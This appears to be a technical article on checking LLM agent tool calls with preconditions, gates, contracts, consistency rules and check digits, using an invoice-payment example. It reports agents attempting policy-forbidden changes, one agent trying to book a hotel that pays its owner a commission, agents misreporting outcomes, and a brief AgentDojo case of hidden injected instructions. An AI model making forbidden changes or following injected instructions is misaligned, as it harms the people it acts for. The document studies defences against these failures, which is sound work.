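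Tool calls can also match their schema and still be wrong. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Luv Verma (2026) tested three small open models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which compares a model's calls with the expected tool and arguments. Two of the models already produced valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema left their accuracy at about 55%. For the third, Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised valid calls from 84.5% to 100% but correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. The gain in correct calls may have come from calls that were right in substance but badly formatted.

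A schema also can't catch a tool call that the agent shouldn't have made, because a call to an unsuitable tool can still have valid arguments. When none of the available tools suited the request, Mistral-7B correctly made no call in only 46% of cases.

Sometimes nearly all the errors fall in one field. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) compared two ways of obtaining tool calls from a small model. Both always produced valid calls, but enforcing the tool's schema cut the share of correct calls by 43.5 percentage points, to 48.0%. All 104 incorrect calls had the wrong duration in minutes, and in 102 of them nothing else was wrong. The parser accepted these calls because each duration was a value the schema allowed.

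### Why model errors pass more often than random ones

Random corruption usually makes a value malformed. Replacing one of the seven characters in the total 1080.00 with another printable character at random leaves a number only about one time in ten, so a simple type check catches roughly 90% of these errors.

A model that misreads the same total is more likely to return another plausible amount, such as the subtotal (900.00), the tax (180.00) or 1,800.00. The type and range checks accept all three.

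Training teaches a model to produce text that is likely in its context, so its mistakes tend to be values that would also be likely there. People who write schemas try to accept every value that could reasonably appear in a field, so their schemas tend to accept these mistakes too. With constrained generation, if enforcement works, every remaining error satisfies the schema, so checking the reply against the same schema again detects none of them.

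A tighter range doesn't solve the problem, because an upper limit low enough to reject 1,800.00 would also reject every genuine invoice for that amount or more.

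## How do preconditions and postconditions guard a tool call?

A range check accepts the misread total of 1,800.00, but a precondition can compare it with the purchase order before any money moves. A harness that guards the payment tool would go through these steps:

1. Read the current state: the invoice record, the purchase order, the supplier's record and any earlier payments.
2. Test the precondition against that state and the arguments of the proposed call. If it fails, don't run the tool.
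3. Run the tool.
4. Read the state again and test the postcondition.
5. Mark the invoice as paid, or stop and return a reason that names the failed condition.

The two conditions might look like this:

```
can_pay(call, state):
    invoice.status == "approved"
    and no payment in state has invoice_id == call.invoice_id
    and call.amount == invoice.total
    and call.amount <= order.amount_unpaid
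    and call.account == supplier.account

was_paid(call, state):
    exactly one payment in state has invoice_id == call.invoice_id
    and payment.amount == call.amount
    and payment.account == call.account
    and payment.status == "executed"
```

The misread total satisfies the third line of `can_pay` because the agent stored 1,800.00 in the invoice record and now copies it from there. The total fails the fourth line because only 1,080.00 is unpaid on the order. That line uses "at most" rather than "equal to" because suppliers may bill an order in parts. A misreading of 1,008.00 would therefore still pass.

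The postcondition checks only whether the tool did what the call asked. Without the fourth line of `can_pay`, the bank would have sent 1,800.00 and every line of `was_paid` would still have been true.

Checking before the call matters most when the action is irreversible. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses the term "clean failure" for an action that has no effect, so the agent can try again. A check before the call turns some silent errors into clean failures, but it also raises some false alarms. *StateMirror* (2026) applies the same idea to coding agents and counts a tool call as hallucinated if any assumption behind it, such as that a package is installed, is false in the current environment.

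### Reading back after the call

A tool's reply can differ from what the tool did. For example, a bank may make a payment and the network may then lose the confirmation. An agent that treats the missing reply as a failure and retries will pay twice.

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested a wrapper that reads the state whenever a reply is unclear. Its postcondition check returns true, false or unknown. If true, the wrapper reports success. If false, it repeats the call with the same idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise and ignore a repeated request. If unknown, perhaps because the database has not caught up, it waits and reads again. For invoices, the check requires a row with the right invoice number and amount, because a write that stops halfway can leave an incomplete row.

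The experiment compared the wrapper with an agent that simply retried, using a simulator that injected timeouts, delayed updates, partial writes and conflicts, with 25 runs per setting. At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with a duplicate action from 76% to 20% on an invoice task and from 72% to 20% on a task that activates a customer account. Success on the account task rose from 64% to 100%, but success on the invoice task was 96% even without the wrapper. The final invoice record usually looked right even when the agent had written it more than once, so a test of the final state would have missed most of the duplicates.

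Across tasks and fault levels, four of the six reductions in duplicates were statistically significant. In a separate test, a version that checked the state but never retried did at least as well as the full wrapper, so most of the benefit probably came from reading the state back. The wrapper can still fail when it reads outdated data, because a copy of the payments table made before a payment won't show it.

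Reading back the actual state can also correct what an agent reports. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) tested postcondition checks on cases where the tool's reply contradicted that state. The checks cut incorrect final claims by 28 percentage points across 144 matched pairs of runs, and by 52 points in 27 pairs where the tool had done only part of a job. They made no difference for a GPT model that already reported uncertain results cautiously. *StateAct* (2026) gives its final checker the task and access to the saved files, but not the agent's messages or plan, so that the agent's account doesn't influence the check.

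### Tools that enforce rules and tools that permit any valid call

Some tools check their own preconditions. In the retail part of tau2-bench, the customer-service test that Advani used, the tool that cancels an order first checks that the order is still pending and that the reason is valid. If either check fails, it raises an error and changes nothing. The airline part's cancellation tool checks only that the reservation exists, so it will cancel a booking even when the airline's written policy forbids it.

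Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call the retail tool self-enforcing and the airline tool policy-permissive. A permissive tool's policy exists only as text in the model's prompt, and a call that breaks it looks like any other successful call. A gate, deterministic code that allows or rejects a proposed action before it runs, can add the missing check.

### The airline experiment

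Reddy and colleagues ran the 50 airline tasks five times each, with gpt-4o-mini as the agent and gpt-4.1 simulating the customer. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had raised an error. They then ran the same tasks with four gates in front of the tools that change records.

Each gate reads the tool's name, its arguments and the database. It changes nothing and calls no model. When a gate rejects a call, the agent receives the reason in place of a tool result and can choose another action. (If a gate itself crashes, this harness lets the call through.)

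| Gate | What it blocks | Rejections | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | Cancellations that break the rules on fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken | 161 | 100% |
| Read before write | Changes to a record the agent has not read in this session | 90 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | Wrong charges for free bags, or removal of bags against policy | 42 | 5% |
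| Passenger count | Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 100% |

The rejection counts combine several sets of runs. With the gates, the success rate rose from 29.6% (74 of 250 runs) to 42.0% (105 of 250). Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison with 15 new random seeds per task, and success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with its estimated chance of solving a task five times in a row rising from 8.0% to 26.0%.

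Most of the gain came from the 26 of 50 tasks in which a gate fired. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, accounting for 25 of the 31 extra successes. The change on the other 24 tasks was small enough to be due to chance.

The gates also helped gpt-5.2, a much stronger model, whose success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. They rejected calls in 43 of its 250 runs, so it was still attempting forbidden changes. But Reddy and colleagues did not replicate this result, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. Newer models may attempt fewer forbidden changes.

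In one task, the customer gives the agent false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled it correctly in 16 of 16 attempts, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16. The gate reads the booking directly, so the customer's false information doesn't affect the result of the check.

For the last column of the table, Reddy and colleagues counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoids the call. This criterion can count justified rejections as wrong when a gate enforces an order of steps. For example, the read-before-write gate rejects a valid change until the agent has looked up the record. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a similar case from a different set of gates on the same benchmark. The policy forbids flight changes on basic-economy tickets, so the reference solution upgrades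 the ticket before changing the flight. The agent tried to change the flight first, and the gate correctly rejected the call, even though the call appears in the reference solution.

The baggage gate rejected 40 calls that the reference solutions make, and an unfortunate order of steps is less likely to explain these rejections. Reddy and colleagues conclude that every gate needs its own audit, and they credit nearly all of the gain to the cancellation gate. The evidence for crediting that gate is thin. The four gates together raised success by 12 points, but removing the cancellation gate from a larger set of five lowered success by only 2 points. Removing any one of the other gates raised success by 3 to 6 points.

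The experiment also does not show why agents recovered after a rejection. A gate's rejection includes a reason, which is useful information, and Reddy and colleagues did not test a gate that gives no reason. They did not test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would work as well, either. They wrote the gates from the airline's policy but had only one set of tasks to evaluate them on, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks could be smaller.

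### When a gate is worth adding

Reddy and colleagues also tried gates where they expected no benefit. On eight retail tasks, 40 of 64 runs succeeded without gates and 37 of 64 with them, a difference that could be chance. The gates repeated checks the retail tools already made, and a bug in one gate blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a gate based on the tools' schemas never fired in 200 tasks, and the success rate was 52.5% without the gate and 51.0% with it. Errors there were mostly wrong sequences of calls, and bad calls usually produced an error message anyway.

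The retail result doesn't mean that retail tools enforce every rule. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested gates that a program, partly using a language model, had derived from the written policies. With gates, the share of data-changing calls that violated the policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks and from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks. The airline figure without gates depends heavily on the rule that the customer must confirm changes, and drops to 36.8% if one confirmation may cover several changes. The agent also made fewer changes to airline data with gates, 116 compared with 353.

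A gate can therefore help only if the agent sometimes makes calls that the tool permits but the policy forbids. On eight airline tasks chosen because they often provoke violations, the gain was 30 points rather than 12. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark to confirm their result. The closest candidate was WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks, but only one of their five gates for it ever fired.

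Above all, code must be able to check the rule from the current state and the call's arguments. It can check "No cancellation after the first flight" if the database records which flights the passenger has taken, but it can't check "Cancel only for a good reason". In the flight-booking test environment of *PROBE* (2026), ordinary code can check 16 of the 20 policies. The other four initially relied on a language model to judge, for example, whether the agent had obtained explicit confirmation or disclosed internal pricing.

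### Admitting only checked results

The airline gates protect the database from the agent, but the same kind of contract can also protect the agent's later steps from a bad tool result. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate trusted state S, a list of named and typed values that later steps may rely on. Each tool t has a contract {P} t {Q} in Hoare's notation, where the precondition P tests S and the postcondition Q tests S together with the tool's result r.

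When the model asks for a tool, ToolGate searches for suitable ones and ranks them. It skips any tool whose precondition is false in S. It then runs the best remaining tool and tests the postcondition:

- If Q(S, r) is true, the result enters the trusted state and the model can see it.
- If Q(S, r) is false, S stays as it was. ToolGate discards the result, marks the tool as failed and tries the next one.

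If no candidate passes, the procedure stops with an explicit failure.

In an example from the paper, a user asks about the weather in New York. The first tool reports 72 degrees and sun, but its contract also requires humidity, so ToolGate rejects the result. A second tool reports the same weather and a humidity of 65%, and ToolGate accepts it. The user never asked for the humidity, so the postcondition rejected a usable answer. It would also have accepted a wrong temperature, such as 27 degrees, because it tests only that the temperature is a number.

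Liu and colleagues compared versions of ToolGate on three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that connects agents to real services. The average success rates were:

| Version | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 57.0% | 38.0% |
| No precondition check | 52.5% | 34.5% |
| No postcondition check | 46.2% | 30.9% |
| Neither check | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| ToolChain*, the best competing method | 51.5% | 34.2% |

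The postcondition mattered more than the precondition for both models, possibly in part because it catches empty results, which tools often return with a normal status. ToolGate rejected 29.4% of all calls, 17.6% on a precondition and 11.8% on a postcondition, and over half of the postcondition rejections were for empty results. But an empty list can also be correct, for example when a supplier has no unpaid invoices, and the rejection counts don't separate such cases from real faults.

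The lead over ToolChain* is also small in absolute terms. For GPT-5.2, it is about two tasks out of 33 in repository management and two out of 40 in financial analysis.

When a postcondition fails, ToolGate discards the result and tries the next tool. This suits tools that look things up, but discarding a payment tool's result would not reverse the payment, and trying another payment tool could send the money again. A harness for payments should instead stop after a failed postcondition, or retry only after confirming that no payment went out.

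### Requiring a proof before each call

Whoever writes a gate has to work out in advance which calls are harmful. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes that the people involved instead write down only what must always remain true and a model of what each tool can do. With every call, the agent must then submit a mathematical proof that the call keeps those conditions true. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

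Let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the contract, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that calling the tool with input i in state s can lead to state s′. The agent has to prove that

for every s′, if D(i, s, s′) then C(s′).

The agent must prove this for every permitted state s consistent with what it can see, so if a fact is hidden, the call must be safe whether or not that fact is true. The agent must also show that D allows at least one s′. Otherwise, any call that the tool's model doesn't cover would trivially satisfy the condition.

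In the paper's main example, an agent books a trip with a budget of 2,000 euros. After it has committed 900 euros, it can prove that a booking of at most m euros is safe exactly when 900 + m ≤ 2,000. This means m can be up to 1,100, and nobody has to set a limit for each payment.

The contract also requires suitable hotels, which no formula can define. The parties therefore agree on an "expert", here a particular model with a fixed prompt, that rates hotels from photos and reviews. The Airlock records each rating, and the formal condition is that every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agent's owner a commission, but the Airlock rejects the call because the hotel has no rating. The expert then rates it 5. Asking again returns the same 5, so the agent can't retry until it gets a higher rating. It books a different hotel, rated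 8.

This method turns a judgement into a value that code can test, but the judgement can still be wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that someone could write a hotel description to win a high rating, and the proof for that booking would still be valid.

Their guarantee holds in the real world only under further assumptions, two of which concern what the records mean. Fidelity means the recorded state continues to describe the world accurately. Adequacy means that meeting the written conditions gives the parties the protection they want. A contract that asks for a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match is inadequate, because an agent could satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip.

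Ciliberto and colleagues give machine-checked proofs of their formal results, but they have not tested the system on working agents, so it is unknown how often agents would find the proofs they need in time or how much compute the search would take.

### Blocking a wrong call and finding the right one

A gate guarantees only that a call it rejects will not run. In one airline task, the agent kept proposing changes that the gate rejected, and it failed all five runs. On three tasks where gates fired, gpt-5.2 did worse with gates than without them. Blocking the 1,800.00 payment prevents a loss, but the supplier remains unpaid until someone reads the invoice correctly.

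The gate can also block a correct call. Yu and colleagues also used the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. One rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. It stopped every payment to an attacker's account, but it also blocked a legitimate payment. In that task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the correct account number appears only in that file. Nothing in the gate's trusted facts distinguished the biller's account from an attacker's.

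The last line of `can_pay` avoids this problem by comparing the account with the supplier's record. This check works only if the record comes from an independent source. If the agent filled in the supplier's account from the same invoice, the line compares the invoice with itself and always passes. Yu and colleagues reduce this risk by letting their gate use only tool results and the user's messages as facts, never the agent's claims.

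The wording of a rule determines what happens when a fact is missing. Suppose nobody has recorded whether a manager approved an invoice. The precondition "pay only if approved" blocks the payment, but the prohibition "do not pay if refused" lets it through. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer preconditions for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

Neither wording helps if the company never records the fact. If the warehouse doesn't record deliveries, a precondition that requires a delivery record will block every invoice. Without that precondition, the agent will pay invoices even when the goods never arrived.

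## How do consistency rules between fields work on model outputs?

Many documents contain the same information more than once, so a misread figure often contradicts another figure on the same page. A consistency rule is an assertion that two or more values agree, such as the earlier check that an invoice's subtotal and tax add up to its total. Unlike the precondition on the payment tool, this rule doesn't need a purchase order.

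### Rules from data validation

Engineers developed most of these rules before language-model agents existed, first for databases and later for machine-learning training data. Errors in training data are often silent, because a model trained on bad data still finishes training and makes predictions. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) warns that such errors can cancel any gains in speed and accuracy. Google released its own checking software as TensorFlow Data Validation.

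*Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes "unit tests" for data, built at Amazon. A unit test is a small automatic test of one part of a program. The user lists the rules, and the software, now called Deequ, computes the statistics and reports which rules failed. In the paper's example, which checks a video service's viewing logs, every row must have a customer number, every viewing must start before it ends, and the log can't contain more titles than the service offers.

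A schema tests only what Schelter and colleagues call syntactic accuracy. If a shop lists a red product as "blue", the value passes because blue is a colour. A consistency rule can also catch some semantic errors because it compares the value with others that depend on the same facts.

Chu, Ilyas and Papotti, in *Discovering Denial Constraints* (2013), express many such rules in one form. A denial constraint lists conditions that must never all be true at once. For any two taxpayers a and b, one of their examples is

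not (a.state = b.state and a.salary < b.salary and a.rate > b.rate)

A consistency rule can forbid anyone from paying a higher tax rate than someone in the same state who earns more. A functional dependency is a simpler case, in which one field determines another, so two people with the same postcode must live in the same state. A conditional functional dependency applies only to certain values, such as the rule that anyone who lives in Denver lives in Colorado. These kinds of rules can compare values but can't add them, so checking an invoice's total needs ordinary code.

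For the invoice agent, the rules might be:

| Kind of rule | Example | A mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every invoice has a total | The model leaves the total out |
| Uniqueness | No two invoices have the same supplier and invoice number | The agent records one invoice twice |
| Functional dependency | All invoices from one supplier show the same bank account | The model misreads the account on one of them |
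| Conditional functional dependency | Suppliers in France bill in euros | The model writes USD |
| Denial constraint | No invoice is due before its own date | The model swaps day and month |
| Limit on a batch | The share of invoices without a due date stays near its usual level | The model stops reading due dates |

Only some of these rules are exact checks. Others have legitimate exceptions, such as a French supplier that bills in dollars or a supplier that changes banks. Rules that software finds by searching existing data need particular care. Chu and colleagues point out that first name determines gender in their table of eight taxpayers, though the only first name that occurs twice is Mark.

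*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) applies consistency rules to model outputs. Its assertions are short functions that take a model's inputs and outputs and return a score for how serious a suspected error is. One assertion for traffic video fires when a car disappears and reappears within a moment. Another fires when a self-driving car's laser scanner detects an object that its camera model does not. A third fires when a heart-rhythm classifier switches from one diagnosis to another and back within 30 seconds.

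Kang and colleagues checked 50 random alarms from each of six assertions by hand and found that 88% to 100% pointed to real model errors, depending on the assertion. These percentages measure the precision of the alarms and don't account for errors that set off no alarm. The lowest, 88%, came from a rule about objects that appear only briefly. The other 12% of that rule's alarms came from mistakes in the code that decides whether boxes in successive frames show the same car. An invoice agent could have the same problem if it matched an invoice line to the wrong order line and then reported a price difference.

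Some of the errors in the video test had confidence scores around the 94th percentile of all detections. A monitor that flagged only low-confidence detections would have missed them, but a consistency rule doesn't use the model's confidence.

### What the invoice's equations reveal

Suppose the model extracts every figure on the example invoice (12 items at 45.00 and 3 at 120.00, for 900.00 plus 180.00 tax) and the harness takes the tax rate of 20% from the company's own tax table. Four equations should then hold. If the model misreads just one field, these are the equations that fail:

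| Misread field | Quantity × price = line amount | Line amounts add up to subtotal | 20% of subtotal = tax | Subtotal + tax = total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | fails | | | |
| Unit price | fails | | | |
| Line amount | fails | fails | | |
| Subtotal | | fails | fails | fails |
| Tax | | | fails | fails |
| Total | | | | fails |

When the model returns 1,800.00 as the total, only the last equation fails, and the others help show which of its three figures is wrong. The lines still add up to 900.00, which supports the subtotal, and the tax is still 20% of the subtotal, which supports the tax. If only one field is wrong, it must be the total. However, the equations can't distinguish a wrong quantity from a wrong unit price, because both fields appear only in the first equation.

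For a payment, it is safer for the harness to have the model read the total again than to replace it with the calculated 1,080.00. Overwriting the total could hide a supplier's misprint of 1,800.00 or a delivery charge that the equations leave out. Kang and colleagues automate a similar repair, replacing an inconsistent value with the most common one for the same object, but they use the result as training data.

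The other equations also catch pairs of errors that cancel out in the last equation. If the model misreads the subtotal as 1,620.00 and the total as 1,800.00, the lines no longer add up to the subtotal and the tax is no longer 20% of it. If the model reads both the tax and the total 50.00 too low, their difference is still 900.00, and only the tax-rate equation fails. With all four equations, two misread fields can cancel only if they are the quantity and unit price of the same line. That could easily happen if the model confuses the two columns, since 45 items at 12.00 also cost 540.00. The company would pay the right amount, but its stock records would show 33 items too many.

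Larger groups of errors can also pass the checks. Suppose the model misreads the unit price of 45.00 as 54.00 and then calculates the remaining figures instead of copying them. It would return a line amount of 648.00, a subtotal of 1,008.00, tax of 201.60 and a total of 1,209.60, and every equation would hold. Telling the model in the prompt that the figures must add up might encourage it to calculate them this way.

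The equations can catch errors only if the harness gets each figure separately. If it calculates the subtotal from the extracted lines, they will always add up to the subtotal, even when one of them is wrong.

Rules about dates tend to be weaker because they are often inequalities, such as requiring that the due date not come before the invoice date. Suppose the invoice of 4 March 2026 is due on 18 March. If the model swaps day and month and records the invoice date as 3 April, the output breaks the rule. But if the model records the invoice date correctly, the rule accepts any due date from 4 March onwards. If the supplier's record gives a payment term of 14 days, the harness can instead require the due date to be exactly 14 days after the invoice date. The output still passes if the model records the same wrong year in both dates.

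The currency rule shows why an error message should name every field that a rule compares. Suppose the agent picks a Polish supplier instead of the French one with a similar name. The currency, euros, then doesn't match the supplier's country. If the error message were only "wrong currency", it would prompt the agent to change the currency, which it had read correctly, instead of the supplier. The rule would miss the error if the agent picked a German supplier, since German companies also bill in euros.

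### Comparing values with their source

A source-grounding rule requires that each value the model presents as copied appear in the source text. The misread total, 1,800.00, fails because it isn't in the invoice. The calculated figures that satisfied all the equations, including 648.00 and 1,008.00, fail for the same reason.

The equations catch mistakes that grounding misses. If the model returns 900.00 as the total, the number passes grounding because it appears on the page, but the subtotal and tax don't add up to it. If the model swaps the quantity and unit price, the output still passes both kinds of rule. To catch the swap, the harness would need to track which column each number came from.

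Grounding is an exact check only for values that the model should copy unchanged. The page may show "4 March 2026" or "1.080,00" where the record has 2026-03-04 and 1080.00, so the harness must convert both to one format before comparing them. It also shouldn't require a match for values that the model has to work out. If the invoice gives only "payable within 14 days", the correct due date appears nowhere on it. And if the invoice is a scan, the text may contain a misreading, which the model then copies.

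The same comparison works between the steps of an agent, where one step's output should reappear in the next step's input. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check in a set of fifteen diagnostic tools. Most of the tools use a language model as a judge, but this one uses fixed rules. It compares a model call's input with its output, using text patterns and approximate matching, and lists any value that the model cut short, altered or invented.

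Mulian and colleagues ran the tools on recorded model calls from CUGA, an IBM system in which several specialised agents pass work to one another. CUGA had attempted 24 AppWorld tasks with each of three models. The tools found several mismatches between steps. For example, according to its instructions, the planning agent would receive a summary of key observations, but its input sometimes contained none. Another input had a field named "applications", but the field was "available_apps" in the next agent's instructions.

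The tools flagged issues at rates of 64% to 88%, so a harness that stopped at every flag would finish few tasks. Mulian and colleagues attribute these rates to the tools' sensitivity to any deviation from the written requirements, and say that many of the minor issues did not cause a task to fail. They don't report how many flags were correct, so the study gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate for the consistency check.

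The researchers instead used the flags to improve CUGA's prompts, then tested the new prompts on 204 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents operate websites. Average success rose from 41% to 45% with GPT-4o, from 32% to 35% with Llama 4 Maverick and from 30% to 34% with Mistral Medium. All three models are now old. The gains are weak evidence for consistency rules in particular, because the diagnosis behind them drew on many tools and no check blocked anything while the agents were running.

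A rule that compares steps can only detect changes between them, so it accepts a misreading that every later step copies.

### Rules for a whole batch

Some errors are visible only across many records. Suppose a new version of the model drops every decimal point, making all amounts 100 times too large. The invoice's first line becomes 12 × 4,500 = 54,000 and its total becomes 108,000, so all four equations still hold. The upper limit of 50,000 rejects this invoice, but it accepts one for 54.00 that has become 5,400. A grounding rule that ignores punctuation, to allow for different number formats, would accept both. A rule that compares batches would detect the error, because the week's median invoice would be 100 times its usual size.

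Missing values are another example. The due date is optional, so a record without one is valid. Suppose the company receives 200 invoices a week and about 5% of them show no due date. The number of records without a due date would average 10 a week, with a standard deviation (a measure of its usual spread) of about 3. In their video example, Schelter and colleagues issue a warning when the number of new records is more than three standard deviations from its past average, and an error when it is more than four. The same limits would produce a warning at 20 missing due dates and an error at 23. If the model began to miss five more dates each week, the total would usually still be too low to trigger a warning.

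Deequ can also test how well other columns predict a given column. In the video logs, a small model trained on the data should predict a viewer's country from the postcode and city with 99% precision. If the precision drops, one of the columns probably contains errors, even if every value is still valid.

Batch rules compare new data with old data, so they can't detect an error that was there from the start. They also don't identify which records are wrong, and a harmless change, such as the arrival of a large new supplier that never prints due dates, can trigger a false alarm. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports a method whose precision averaged 2.1 times that of an earlier method in a case study at a large technology company. Precision can't exceed 100%, so more than half of the earlier method's alarms must have been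 false in at least some cases.

A batch rule also needs a complete batch. If the agent pays each invoice right after reading it, a weekly check comes too late to stop the payments.

### Runtime checks in data analysis

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency rules inside RADAR, a working agent that answers questions about collections of data files. Such an agent can easily produce silent errors, because a query on the wrong rows runs as smoothly as one on the right rows. In one task, a competing agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It joined the tables without specifying which rows matched, so the database paired every row in one ranking with every row in the other and returned a well-formed table of 25 rows.

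RADAR's agent can act only through eight typed operators, such as one that inspects a column and one that runs a database query. Each call declares its inputs, and the harness records details such as their column names and row counts. It can then check the next proposed operation against these records. In the ranking task, RADAR rejected a query before it ran because it had two five-row inputs and no pairing condition. The agent then paired the entries by rank.

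Another rule rejects a filter for a value that the column doesn't contain. For example, a column may hold only "USA" and "Canada" while the agent filters for "United States". The harness must have seen every value in the column to be sure of this. Let L be the list of values that the inspection returned, d the number of distinct values in the column, and τ the longest list that the inspection may return. The list counts as complete only if

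0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d,

which means that L contains d values, without repeats. If the agent has seen only a preview of the column, the harness skips the rule and lets the query run.

Completeness proves that the value is absent, but filtering for an absent value isn't always a mistake. If someone asks how many orders came from Mexico and there were none, a filter for Mexico is correct. RADAR would reject the query, but the rejection lists the actual values, so the agent could work out that the answer is zero. When a query runs and returns no rows, RADAR reports the possible causes and leaves the decision to the agent.

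Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with six other agents on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for all of them. The closest competitor was DS-STAR, in which a model repeatedly verifies the agent's plan. RADAR made 289 silent errors and gave no answer on 24 tasks, while DS-STAR made 405 silent errors and gave no answer on 84. RADAR therefore didn't reduce silent errors simply by refusing to answer more often. The silent error count includes only answers that scored zero, so partly correct answers could contain more silent errors.

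Much of the improvement came from how RADAR explores the files before the analysis. When Yan and colleagues gave the agent only basic information about the files, silent errors rose from 289 to 409, slightly more than DS-STAR made. When they switched off the runtime checks instead, silent errors rose to 377. That test also removed the diagnostic messages and the automatic repair of failed queries, so the 88 additional errors can't all be attributed to losing the rejections. Yan and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the checks. On the 72 easy tasks of one benchmark, RADAR's accuracy was 80.6% and DS-STAR's was 86.1%, a difference of about four tasks.

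The researchers assigned each silent error to one main category. Their percentages correspond to roughly these counts:

| Main error | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection of data | 171 | 161 |
| Wrong transformation of data | 120 | 38 |
| Wrong calculation, wrong output or unsupported data | 114 | 90 |
| All silent errors | 405 | 289 |

RADAR made about two thirds fewer transformation errors than DS-STAR. Its rules can check many things in this category, such as the row counts before and after a join. It made almost as many scope and selection errors as DS-STAR, and these were more than half of its 289 remaining errors. If a question asks about 2023 and the agent filters for 2022, the query is consistent with the data as long as the column contains 2022. To detect the mistake, the harness would have to compare the filter with the meaning of the question, which RADAR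 leaves to the language model.

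## What do bookkeeping and check digits teach about designing invariants?

The consistency rules for invoices work because invoices happen to contain redundant information. Clerks and engineers have long added redundancy on purpose, through check digits, control totals and double-entry bookkeeping. Accountants know which errors these methods miss, and an invoice agent can make the same errors.

### Check digits

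A check digit is an extra digit, calculated from the others, at the end of an identifying number. Most payment cards use a formula that Hans Peter Luhn, an IBM engineer, patented in 1960. Suppose the company wants to add a Luhn digit to the supplier number 4720:

1. Double every second digit, starting with the last. The 0 stays 0 and the 7 becomes 14.
2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9, so the 14 becomes 5.
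3. Add everything up: 4 + 5 + 2 + 0 = 11.
4. Choose the digit that brings the sum to a multiple of 10. Here it is 9, so the full number is V47209.

Software that later receives the number repeats the calculation. If the agent misreads the 7 as a 1, the sum is 4 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 9 = 17, and the check fails. The check fails for any single wrong digit. The doubling step turns the digits 0 to 9 into 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which are all different, so a wrong digit always changes the sum by 1 to 9.

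Swapping the first two digits gives 74209, with a sum of 26, which also fails. But swapping the last two gives 47290, with a sum of 20, which passes. The formula misses a swap of adjacent digits only when they are 0 and 9. It also misses every swap of two digits with one digit between them, such as the swap that gives 27409, because it treats both positions alike.

ISBN-10, the book number that publishers used until the end of 2006, closes these gaps. It multiplies the ten digits by 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and the sum must be divisible by 11. The number of *The C Programming Language* begins 0-13-110362, which gives

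10×0 + 9×1 + 8×3 + 7×1 + 6×1 + 5×0 + 4×3 + 3×6 + 2×2 = 80.

The next multiple of 11 is 88, so the check digit is 8. If the check digit works out to 10, the publisher prints an X. A wrong digit changes the sum by its weight times the size of the error. A swap changes it by the difference between the two weights times the difference between the two digits. All these factors lie between 1 and 10, and 11 is prime, so the change is never a multiple of 11.

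| Error | Luhn | ISBN-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong digit | Catches all | Catches all |
| Two different neighbouring digits swapped | Misses 2 of the 90 possible pairs | Catches all |
| Two digits swapped with one between them | Misses all | Catches all |
| A random number instead of the right one | Misses 1 in 10 | Misses 1 in 11 |

A check digit also strengthens the lookup in the vendor table. No two valid numbers differ in just one digit, so misreading one digit can't produce another supplier's number. But neither check can detect that the agent picked the wrong supplier. The formula is public, so a model that invents a supplier number can also calculate a matching check digit.

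### Control totals

Suppliers don't print check digits on amounts. Accounting departments can protect amounts with control totals, which someone calculates for a batch of records before processing and compares with the same totals afterwards. Suppose a clerk prepares three invoices for the agent:

| | Supplier number | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First invoice | 47209 | 1,080.00 |
| Second invoice | 31856 | 450.00 |
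| Third invoice | 60426 | 2,310.00 |
| Sum | 139,491 | 3,840.00 |

The clerk notes the record count (3), the batch total (3,840.00) and the hash total (139,491), which is the sum of the supplier numbers. A hash total is a sum that has no use except as a check.

If the agent skips an invoice, the count is wrong. If it reads the first amount as 1,800.00, its batch total comes to 4,560.00. If it records the second invoice under the third supplier, the count and the batch total still agree, but the hash total rises to 168,061. But if it swaps the amounts of the first two invoices, all three totals agree and the first supplier receives 630.00 too little.

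The clerk has to add up the amounts without using the agent's records, so the agent saves less labour. A supplier's monthly statement of unpaid invoices could provide a similar total without the extra work.

### Double entry

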